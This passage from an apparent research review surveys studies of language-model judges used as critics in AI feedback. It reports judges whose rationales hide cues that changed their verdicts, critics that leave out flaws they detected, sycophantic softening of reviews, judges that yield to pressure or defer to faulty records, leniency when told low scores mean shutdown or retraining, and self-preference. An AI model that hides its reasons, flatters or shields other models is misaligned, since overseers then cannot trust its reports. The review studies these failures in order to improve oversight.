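| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Education | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Stories | Human or model | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Ethnicity | −3 | 46% |

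Most acknowledgement rates were at or near zero. On average, verdicts shifted more for stories than for factual answers (23 points versus 18), while rationales mentioned the label less often for stories (2 percent versus 10). Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts strongly favored whichever story had the newer date, but its rationales never mentioned dates.

Qwen3-235B often mentioned the date of a factual answer, yet its verdicts still shifted by 32 points, so mentioning a cue doesn't remove its effect. A mention doesn't prove that the cue had an effect either, since the same judge mentioned the author's ethnicity in nearly half of its rationales for factual answers, but its verdicts hardly moved.

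A weakness of the acknowledgement rate is that it covers all rationales, including those for verdicts that the label didn't change. This makes no difference when the rate is zero, but it matters for Qwen3-235B's 57 percent. At least 32 pairs changed, accounting for 64 of the 200 rationales, and the 86 rationales that didn't mention the date could include all 64.

The judges also wrote their choice before their reason, so the reason could not have guided the choice. Their instructions were to explain briefly and to consider correctness and clarity, which encourages reasons about content. A critic that reasons before choosing might mention more of what influenced it. A date can also be relevant, since a factual answer from 1950 may be outdated. A judge could defend considering the date, but should then include it in the rationale.

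### Newer judges

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku date from 2024, and more recent judges seem harder to sway with labels. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They measured how many more verdicts changed when they added a cue than when they resent the same prompt. None of the models showed a clear bias towards an answer because of its position, because a famous model had supposedly written it, or because most people supposedly preferred it.

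Emotional tone and invented citations still affected the critics' verdicts. These matter more for training than labels do because they are features of the answer itself. A policy can learn to write in a certain tone, but it usually can't attach a label saying that an expert wrote its answer.

The study by Lukassen and colleagues measured verdicts but not rationales. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined both in GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. Each model compared an answer with a copy that had the same substance plus source labels or blocks of evidence. The correct verdict was a tie, which the models were allowed to give. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose the copy with the additions 85.8 percent of the time, and the other two did so about half the time.

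Nearly all the rationales for these choices contained words about sources or citations, and they often described the decorated copy as better supported or easier to verify. So the rationales mostly named the cue, but presented it as a merit although it added nothing. They were faithful even though the verdicts were bad, which helps a reader see what to fix. They don't show that newer judges would disclose a less respectable cause, such as the author's age, because a judge can mention a citation without appearing biased.

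### Rationales that change when the verdict doesn't

A label can also affect a judge's rationale without affecting its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this with five small judge models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the pairs they compared were two paraphrases of the same summary by one language model. Two people each checked 100 pairs, and one saw no clear winner in 94 of them, the other in 92.

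The judges saw each pair under several conditions. In the *blind* condition, there were no labels. In the *true* condition, the labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older extraction program. When both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, the second label was false. The *flipped* condition swapped these labels, and the *placebo* condition used official-looking badges that carried no information.

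Tapwal and colleagues also compared three ways of judging: giving a verdict directly, considering four criteria before the verdict, and collecting evidence before scoring. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose summary 1, chose summary 2 or called a tie, out of 1,000 pairs.

| Condition | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 540 / 460 / 0 | 97 / 63 / 840 | 34 / 29 / 937 |
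| True | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 39 / 36 / 925 |
| Flipped | 800 / 200 / 0 | 683 / 107 / 210 | 39 / 38 / 923 |
| Placebo | 960 / 40 / 0 | 540 / 220 / 240 | 39 / 33 / 928 |

The labels clearly changed the direct verdicts, and their mere presence seems to have pushed the judges towards summary 1. A judge that favoured language models would have switched to summary 2 when the labels flipped, but Gemma still chose summary 1 in 800 cases, and the other four judges did the same in at least 750. If the presence of labels was the cause, even a rationale that cited the label ("the language model's summary is better") would have misdescribed it.

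To see whether rationales changed even when the verdict did not, the researchers took the pairs where a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels and measured the distance between its two rationales, from 0 for the same meaning to 1 for the opposite. They report distances of about 0.75 to 0.81, which would mean that two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts were close to opposites. That is hard to believe, particularly as the same measure gave values below 0.3 when they padded one of the summaries. The figures may instead be the share of rationales that changed by more than some threshold, a measure the researchers also define. They also report no comparison with a harmless rewording of the prompt, which would change the rationales somewhat too.

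A more informative measure is how often the wording leaned towards the label when the verdict stayed the same. This happened in about 43 percent of Mistral 7B's rationales and 25 to 35 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's, but in at most 10 percent for the other three judges. So some judges adjust their reasons to fit a label that didn't change their verdict.

### Fixing the evidence before the score

In the evidence-first procedure, the judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, quoting the passages that support each note but giving no verdict. The notes are then final, and the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only them. Finally, the scores are combined into a verdict, with a justification that must refer to the notes.

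As the table shows, evidence-first judging nearly eliminated the effect of labels. When the researchers corrected flipped labels after the verdict, judges changed 76 to 85 percent of their direct verdicts but only 5 to 22 percent of their evidence-first verdicts.

Most evidence-first verdicts were ties, however. A tie is right when two summaries are nearly equal, but a judge that always called a tie would also look perfect on this test. The criteria-first results suggest that allowing ties does not fully explain the evidence-first result. That procedure also allowed them, yet Gemma's ties fell from 840 in the blind condition to about 210 when labels were added. Writing down quoted evidence therefore seems to have protected the verdict in a way that thinking about criteria did not. Criteria may even have made the judges more susceptible to padding, which moved 9 to 14 percent of criteria-first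 verdicts towards the padded summary, compared with 4 to 11 percent of direct ones. That is a warning for rubric-based critics, though the judges were small and the study gives no margins of error.

Tapwal and colleagues don't test whether an evidence-first judge still notices moderate differences in quality. Zhao and colleagues show why this matters. They wrote 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations left out a reasoning step. In 91 pairs, both human annotators preferred the complete answer. Strict instructions to ignore citations stopped judges from choosing the worse answer, but also made them declare ties when one answer was better.

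Removing citation formatting before judging worked better than telling the judge to ignore it. In the first of two calls, a model rewrites each answer as a record that omits the formatting but keeps the answer's reasoning and gaps. In the second, a judge compares the records. Across the reported settings, the judge chose the better answer in 96.5 to 100 percent of cases. A developer can simply leave out an attached label, but removing a cue like tone takes a rewrite, and a rewrite that accidentally repairs or drops a flaw would hide it from the critic.

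Judges can also gather evidence and then give a verdict that contradicts it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to run code and query databases, but a false note from a supposed expert still overturned up to 40 percent of their correct verdicts. When either of two Claude judges reversed a correct verdict, it had usually stated the right conclusion in its own words before siding with the note.

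### Searching for unstated causes

A cue-swap experiment can only test a cue that someone has thought of. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for cues, using decisions about job, loan and university applications. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes features that might matter. For each feature, it edits many applications to make two versions of each, one with the feature and one without, and the model under test accepts or rejects both. A feature counts as an unstated cause if it significantly shifts the decisions and the tested model cites it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where its decision differs between the two versions. Counting only those cases avoids the main weakness of the acknowledgement rate.

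The search found unstated causes in all seven models tested. These included familiar ones such as gender and race, where every detected effect favoured women or minority applicants, and new ones such as the formality of a loan application. Most effects were small. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one version but as outweighed by good credit in the other.

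Claude cited religion in 12.4 percent of the flipped decisions, but some of those flips happened by chance. Over 2,500 applications, the 3.7-point difference is a net of about 92 decisions. The reported significance level implies that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If chance flips were evenly split, religion caused only about 90 of the 350, and a faithful rationale would not need to cite it in the others. Claude cited religion in 12.4 percent of the 350, or about 43 decisions. Even if all 43 were among the 90 flips that religion caused, it did not cite religion in about half of those 90.

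To validate the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply certain biases and either hide or state them. The search found 85 percent of the hidden biases and never flagged a stated one as hidden. It can still miss a cause that the proposing model doesn't suggest. It also counts a factor as mentioned even when the model dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, often brought up an applicant's background, sometimes calling it "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background affected the decision anyway, the method would classify the model as transparent even though its rationale was false.

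The same approach would work for critics, with researchers changing an answer's tone or sourcing instead of an applicant's religion. It would show which features of an answer raise its score without being mentioned in the critique.

Rationales can be useful even when they leave out some causes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations help predict how the models will behave in similar cases. In one failure the paper reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that an executive would earn over $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. The prediction reversed when the researchers kept the occupation but changed the person's race and marital status, neither of which the explanation had mentioned.

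### What reasoning models disclose

Models that write out long reasoning before answering have more room to disclose what influenced them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and in 69.7 percent of those its reasoning included an acknowledgment of the hint's influence. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference to this rate.

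These rates are much higher than those Anthropic researchers found in 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. But Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8 percent, so much of the difference may come from the method. Young used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for disclosure. The criterion greatly affects the measured rate. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a classifier that counted certain key phrases as disclosure found it in 97.3 percent of cases. Another classifier, which required the reasoning to show that the answer depended on the hint, found disclosure in 53.9 percent of the same cases.

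Disclosure also depended on the kind of hint. Models disclosed the hint 79.4 percent of the time when it was a leaked answer key, but only 35.5 percent of the time when it was a claim that they had given the same answer before.

The difference between a model's reasoning and its final answer may be the most important result for AI feedback. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 percent and zero. This is not necessarily concealment, since final answers are short and may leave out most of the reasoning. But a pipeline that keeps only a critic's final critique would lose most of these disclosures. In other tests, reasoning models similarly noted flaws while reasoning that they did not mention in their replies.

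There are few comparable figures for the leading closed models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes comprehensive tests of whether written reasoning is faithful. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include such tests in its safety framework reports.

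### Undisclosed causes and undisclosed flaws

A critic's rationale can leave out something that influenced the verdict, such as a label, without leaving out any flaws the critic detected. For example, a judge may favor newer answers without disclosing this, yet still list every mistake in both answers. A rationale can also give the true reason for a verdict but omit a mistake that the judge detected and treated as too small to matter. High rates of unacknowledged cues are therefore only weak evidence that critics leave out flaws.

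The evidence is stronger when the unstated cause of a verdict is itself a flaw in the answer. The judges in Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 study tended to decide against answers with invented citations. If a judge did so because it detected signs that a citation was fake, but wrote only about clarity, it left out a flaw it had detected. The experiment can't show whether this happened because it included no genuine citations for comparison.

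If a critic listed different flaws when only the label changed, that would also be informative. Suppose a critic reports a skipped step in an answer labeled as written in 1950, but not in the same answer labeled 2025. The critic can evidently find the flaw, and measuring detection under both labels could show whether it detected the flaw the second time but left it out of the critique. Marioriyad and colleagues counted mentions of labels, but the rationales from their study could be reused to compare the flaws named under each label.

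The two problems also damage different parts of AI feedback. An undisclosed cause distorts the verdict or score. If a critic favours a certain tone, the policy learns that tone whether or not the critic mentions it, and disclosure helps only if a person reads the rationale and changes something. Counts of changed verdicts can understate the damage when training uses probabilities. Lukassen and colleagues also tested models that give a probability for each answer but no rationale, so they have no way to disclose a cue's influence. For several cues, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.1 on about a fifth of prompts without changing the verdict. A move from 0.6 to 0.7 roughly doubles the gap a preference model learns between the two answers' scores, from 0.4 to 0.85.

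When a critic detects a flaw but doesn't mention it, the written critique suffers most. The score may still be right if the flaw lowered it, but a model revising the answer isn't told to fix the flaw, and an overseer doesn't learn of it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which studies how models explain denied requests, points out that even a correct explanation can mislead when there is a second reason for the decision. For example, an answer might lose a comparison both because it skips a step and because its tone is angry. If the critique mentions only the skipped step, a revision that adds only that step will still lose because of its tone.

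Swapping out one reason at a time can miss such cases, so researchers would have to remove both together.

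## Critics that soften their reports to please or defer

A sycophantic critic shifts its review towards what the user, the author or another authority seems to want. For example, it might leave out an error because the author is fond of the work. A label such as a date can also change a verdict, even when nobody has asked for a particular result.

Politeness and leniency both differ from softening a report to please or defer to someone. A polite critic that writes "step two may need another look" instead of "step two is wrong" has still reported the error. A lenient critic gives high marks no matter who is asking. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found excessive praise in 41.9 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies on moral reasoning, but in only 1.3 percent on economics and 0.3 percent on chemistry. These rates alone don't show whether the model was responding to the user or was generous wherever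 there was no answer key.

The hardest thing to rule out is justified trust. *BASIL* (2025) points out that adding someone's opinion to a prompt may also add evidence. Suppose a critic is 60 percent sure that a proof is correct, and an expert who is right nine times out of ten calls it wrong. Then

P(correct, given the objection) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14

and the critic should change its verdict. An author's fondness for a poem is worth much less as evidence, because people like their bad poems too. A shift is sycophantic to the extent that it exceeds what the comment is worth as evidence.

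### Reviewing the same text for a fond author

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated the request, adding a line such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument", and used GPT-4 to judge whether the new feedback was more positive than the original. The assistants consistently praised a text more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it.

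*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports results for Starling-LM, a small open model. The model's feedback on poems was more positive than its original feedback 70 percent of the time when the user said they liked the poem, and 7 percent of the time when the user said they disliked it. These percentages would have been about the same if the model had ignored the user's opinion. However, Starling's reward model did not seem to increase this kind of sycophancy, although Sharma and colleagues' results had suggested it would.

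This design measures how positive a review is, but a warmer review can still list every fault. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. A model first comments on a Reddit post as if a stranger had written it, then replies to the same post as a message from the user. The researchers compare the stance of the two replies, such as whether each implies that the writer behaved badly, and ignore differences in style. An equivalent test for a critic would plant known flaws in a text and count how many each review names. If a flaw appeared in the neutral review but not in the one for an author fond of the text, the critic may well have detected it and left it out.

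Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2, which is closer to a critic. It was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. On 266 common misconceptions, it rated a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually rated the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the sycophantic answer higher 45 percent of the time. Part of the 95 percent therefore probably reflects a preference for detail.

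The same preference model made more truthful choices when the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthful answers. It evidently had information about truthfulness that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect. This resembles an omission, although the experiment can't show whether the human or the AI labels caused it.

### When someone disputes the verdict

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, had nine leading models judge borderline cases in 14 tasks, mostly about safety and toxicity. The researchers then disputed each verdict for up to ten turns. The scripted objections ranged from mild doubt to a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. Depending on the judge, these objections overturned 25 to 71 percent of verdicts, while an AI persuader that adapted its arguments overturned 62 to 91 percent. Trivial changes to the prompt overturned only 2 to 9 percent.

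Under scripted pressure, 56 to 63 percent of the judges' changes moved away from the right answer. That lowers accuracy, but the judges may still have yielded more readily when they were wrong. Suppose a judge starts with 75 right verdicts out of 100 and changes 20, 12 of them for the worse. It has abandoned 16 percent of its right verdicts (12 of 75) and 32 percent of its wrong ones (8 of 25), which is twice the rate. The nine judges also changed their verdicts most often on cases where they had disagreed with one another from the start, which suggests that yielding is partly a sign of uncertainty.

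Yielding can make a report stricter as well as softer. In the Meta study, pressure tended to make yes-or-no verdicts stricter and ratings on a five-point scale more lenient.

AI judges don't always move towards the challenger's view when they change their answers. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between two answers. The judges almost never changed their choice after a neutral request to reconsider, but they changed it 49 percent of the time when someone argued for the answer they had rejected. When the researchers instead picked the answer to argue for without regard to the judge's first choice, 19.4 percent of choices changed, with no net movement towards the favoured answer. If neutral requests change nothing, about 9 percent of choices moved towards that answer and 11 percent moved away from it. In the latter cases, the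 judge dropped a choice that the challenger agreed with, which simple deference can't explain.

How a counterargument is presented also affects whether a model accepts it. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models the same counterargument either as a user's reply to the model's answer or alongside that answer for comparison. GPT-4.1 adopted the counterargument 36.2 percent of the time when it came from a user and 26.5 percent of the time in the comparison. Only GPT-4o-mini adopted it more often in the comparison. On average, a user who wrote only "The answer should be C" persuaded the models 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 56.1 percent for a full argument in formal language.

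Most critics in AI feedback compare answers once and nobody disputes the result, so they face less pressure to yield. High rates of yielding when challenged are therefore a weak guide to errors in ordinary constitutional training. Those rates matter more for debate, where a judge has to hear someone argue for the wrong answer.

### Telling a judge what its verdict will cause

A critic could also soften its report to spare the model it is evaluating. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,520 fixed responses and three open-weight judges. Each version of the prompt either mentioned no consequences or stated one of three: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

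The largest effect was on subtly harmful responses. A 32-billion-parameter judge based on DeepSeek-R1 labeled 33.1 percent of them unsafe under the neutral prompt, but only 23.3 percent when the prompt said that high scores would lead to deployment. This is odd, because a judge that guards against harm should be stricter when millions of people will use the model.

Average effects were much smaller. The paper reports that the share of responses called unsafe fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across two safety benchmarks, but averaging its detailed results gives 0.3 to 2.6 points. On one benchmark, judges became slightly stricter in three of the nine combinations of judge and consequence. On the other, they also called fewer harmless responses unsafe, so some of the leniency was an improvement. The experiment had no control prompt with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, so it is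 unclear whether the consequences themselves caused the shift.

Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of the DeepSeek-R1 judge's reasoning traces for mentions of the consequences and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But their search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". Thousands of discussions of harmful responses would probably include some of these words by chance, so the search may not have worked as intended.

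### A record that wrongly reports no problem

Critics can also defer to a document. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) took 48 cases where one internet standard had replaced another. For each, they wrote an answer that cited the old standard after its replacement. Judges had to work out whether the citation was out of date from the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. The abstracts they saw contained no sentence announcing the replacement.

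The judges could also receive a line from an official-looking record of which standards were still in force. When the record was correct, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 old standards as "in force". They showed this faulty record in four ways: with the words "in force", with the words "no replacement recorded", as an unverified note from an automated tagger, and with a warning that the record was incomplete.

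The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught, counting only replies that objected because the cited standard had been replaced. The numbers in brackets are false alarms on 48 correct answers, each citing a standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
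| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 (6) | 1 (0) | 6 (0) | 18 (4) | 22 (6) |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 (8) | 9 (0) | 10 (0) | 24 (10) | 23 (8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 (9) | 9 (4) | 11 (5) | 17 (9) | 17 (7) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 (6) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 2 (1) | 5 (1) |

All four judges missed flaws that they could find from the texts alone. The true statement "No replacement recorded" helped little. Calling the record unverified or incomplete led Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude to catch most of the flaws they had stopped catching, but most of their false alarms also returned.

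The sample has only 24 pairs, so at least six verdicts must change in the same direction, with none changing the other way, to reach the usual threshold for significance. The drop was significant for every judge, but the recovery was significant only for Gemini and GPT-5.5 after correction for multiple tests. Deleting a second random half of the replacements gave similar drops, although the two halves shared 12 cases. In an earlier pilot with mostly different deletions, Claude lost only one of 11 catches, so the study is better evidence that deference occurs than of which judge defers most.

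This isn't clearly sycophancy, because an official record is real evidence and nothing in the basic prompt indicated that this one was incomplete. Trusting it also prevented false alarms. The judges' failure was that they usually didn't signal that the texts suggested otherwise. Of the 77 outdated citations they missed under the "in force" line, they raised no objection at all to 75.

### Whether the judges noticed the conflict

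A judge may have detected the problem without reporting it. To test whether the reply format was responsible, Shah and colleagues added an option to report that the record and the evidence disagreed. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. The judges almost never used it on correct answers, so Gemini could evidently tell when there was a conflict. But the new option may also have prompted Gemini to compare the documents, so its result doesn't show what it detected under the original prompt. A new status field had a similar effect on an older Claude model that was working on impossible engineering problems.

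A second possibility is that the judge detected the problem but gave the record more weight. Shah and colleagues doubt that the judges weighed the evidence case by case, because the warning brought back false alarms along with correct catches. But case-by-case weighing could produce the same pattern. Suppose the resemblance between two documents puts the odds of replacement at 4 to 1, and a trusted "in force" line divides those odds by 20. The odds fall to 1 to 5, and the judge accepts the citation. If the line divides the odds by only 2 after a warning, they fall to 2 to 1, and the judge objects. The same calculation applies to a correct citation that merely looks outdated, so the warning would bring back that false alarm too.

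The judge may also never have compared the documents. In one case, the newer document was titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic", meaning that the old standard had lost its status. Gemini still accepted a citation of the old standard when the record listed it as in force. It either didn't use the title or gave the record more weight than the title's explicit statement.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training a probe on Gemma, whose weights are public, to tell replaced standards from merely updated ones, and testing it with and without the record line. If the probe worked equally well both times, the information was present despite the record. If it failed only with the record, the judge probably hadn't made the comparison.

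When a judge raises no objection, asking it for the probability that the old standard was still in force would help to show whether it is withholding a doubt or giving little weight to the evidence of a replacement. An answer of 40 percent would mean it had left out a serious doubt, while 95 percent would mean it treated the record as nearly decisive. Researchers could also strengthen the evidence step by step, ending with a sentence that announces the replacement. A judge should change its verdict at some point in this sequence unless it relies only on the record.

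### What a constitutional critic might defer to

In constitutional training, the critic often has no user to please, but the conversation it evaluates may contain someone's opinion. When a user insists on something false, such as that the moon landing was fake, the Claude 2 preference model sometimes preferred an answer that agreed over one that corrected the mistake. Sharma and colleagues also found that during reinforcement learning against this preference model, Claude 2's feedback followed users' tastes more closely, and it repeated more of their mistakes about who wrote a poem. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

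Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured a related effect in 14 models. They classed agreement as inappropriate when the claim called for correction or qualification. Putting a user profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. These models were answering the user, though, so we can only infer that a critic would reward the same behaviour in another model's answer.

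The policy's confident tone could also influence the critic. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in more and less confident language without changing the scientific content. A confident version might say that something "poses a clear methodological challenge", while a cautious one might say that it "appears challenging". AI reviewers strongly and consistently favoured the confident versions. *When AI reviews science* (2026) also found that AI reviewers penalised cautious wording.

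The cautious rewrites contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. The reviewers may therefore have penalized heavy hedging more than they favored confidence. Either way, a policy rewarded by such a critic would probably learn to express less uncertainty, including uncertainty that readers need to know about. The researchers measured the reviewers' preference but did not train a policy on it.

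The wording of the principle can also matter. In a controlled training experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They wrote rubrics that emphasised these values and others that suppressed them, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model against each kind. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the values. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the result is evidence that particular wording can cause sycophancy in a small model, but not that principles usually do.

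If a principle asks which answer is more supportive, a critic that chooses the one agreeing with a mistaken user may be accurately reporting the quality it was told to look for. Changing the principle to ask for support without false agreement might fix this, but better detection wouldn't.

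## Critics that favour their own answers

A critic with no user to please may still favour an answer because it resembles what the critic would have written. *Self-preference* means that a critic favours its own model's answers more than their quality warrants. A critic is right to pick its own answer when that answer is better, so counting how often critics pick their own answers doesn't measure self-preference.

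In Chen, Wang and colleagues' *Beyond the Surface: Measuring Self-Preference in LLM Judgments* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B and chose its own 52.3 percent of the time. Three outside judges together chose Qwen's answers 54.5 percent of the time. If anything, then, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, even though it chose them more than half the time. The outside judges are a rough standard, though, since they agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons in a separate check.

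### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split a judge's net bias into two kinds of error. Let *a* be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. In those comparisons, the judge gives its own answer an average probability *m* of being the better one. In the rest, where its own answer is worse, it gives it an average probability *u*. Then

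bias = (1 − a)·u − a·(1 − m)

The first term is unearned credit, and the second is unrecognised merit. Take a judge whose own answer is better in 60 of 100 comparisons, with *m* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.4:

bias = 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10

If *m* fell to about 0.73, the two terms would cancel and the bias would be zero. Yet when the judge's own answer was the worse one, the judge would still give it a 40 percent chance of being better. Such a critic looks fair on average but rewards flawed answers and penalises sound ones. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on *u*.

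### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They fine-tuned models on a small number of examples to identify their own summaries. As a model became better at this, its preference for its own summaries grew roughly linearly.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered a rival explanation based on *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Nearly all the judges in their study gave higher ratings to answers with low perplexity, whether or not one of the answers was their own. On this account, judges favour their own answers because the text is familiar, rather than because they wrote it.

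Evidence from model families supports the second explanation. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from models in those families, but never their own answers. Judges still gave answers from other models in their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave the same answers.

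When Awuni and colleagues compared each judge's support for its own model family with its support for the others, Qwen appeared strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi appeared unbiased, at −0.4. This difference arose mostly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When they instead held the answers fixed and changed the judge, both Qwen and Yi showed a bias of 7.6 points.

The judges could also predict text from models in their own family much more easily, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for text from other families. When the researchers accounted for predictability, the family effect shrank by 61 percent but did not disappear. They don't claim that predictability caused the preference.

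Chen and colleagues found that style matters too. When another model rewrote both answers in the same "attractive" style, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This fits either explanation, because rewriting makes an answer both less familiar to the model and harder for it to recognise as its own.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) provides the best recent evidence that judges favour their own answers because they recognise them. Pombal, Rei and Martins asked nine open-weight judges to classify each answer as their own or not. On programming tasks, when judges classified their own code as theirs, they wrongly approved its faulty parts 1.88 times as often as faulty parts of other model families' code. When they classified it as not theirs, the ratio was only 0.72. However, a judge may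 classify code as its own because the code appears correct, in which case recognition wouldn't be the cause of the mistaken approval.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Both explanations assume a large effect, but Roytburg and colleagues argue that most of it is ordinary error. A model that gets a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to that question, so it will often prefer a wrong answer whichever model wrote it. To test this, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and kept the question and the better alternative the same.

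They tested one of their judges, Llama 4 Scout, on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In the 2,146 cases where its own answer was wrong, it gave that answer, on average, a 35.3 percent chance of being the better one. That was only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, so those must have received about 28.8 percent. About 82 percent of what looked like self-preference was therefore a general failure to judge these questions.

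Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies in this way and concluded that evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6 percent of measured self-preference. The figure appears to be a simple average over combinations of judge and task. Some judges favoured other models' wrong answers over their own, and these cases count as reductions of more than 100 percent. Capping them at 100 would lower the average only to about 85 percent.

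The problem with earlier measurements is clearest in the smallest judges. By Chen and colleagues' measure, Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated its own answers by 41.7 points. But Roytburg and colleagues found that it gave its own worse answers a probability of 49.8 percent, and gave other models' worse answers almost exactly the same probability. It was in effect choosing at random, and a weak model that chooses at random will pick its own answer far more often than it should.

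On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the excess for Qwen2.5 models rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 points at 72 billion. Self-preference may therefore be a bigger problem in the capable models that developers would choose as critics.

### Eight current models and 620 medical questions

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found self-preference in every judge they tested. Eight current models each answered 620 questions that practising clinicians had asked, then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. If the other seven ranked an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the difference is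 2.

On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the outside judges did. The table compares this gap in rank with the gap in scores, which run from 0 to 5, and with how often judges ranked their own answer above a competitor's.

| Judge | Places higher | Score difference | Own answer ranked above competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
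| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

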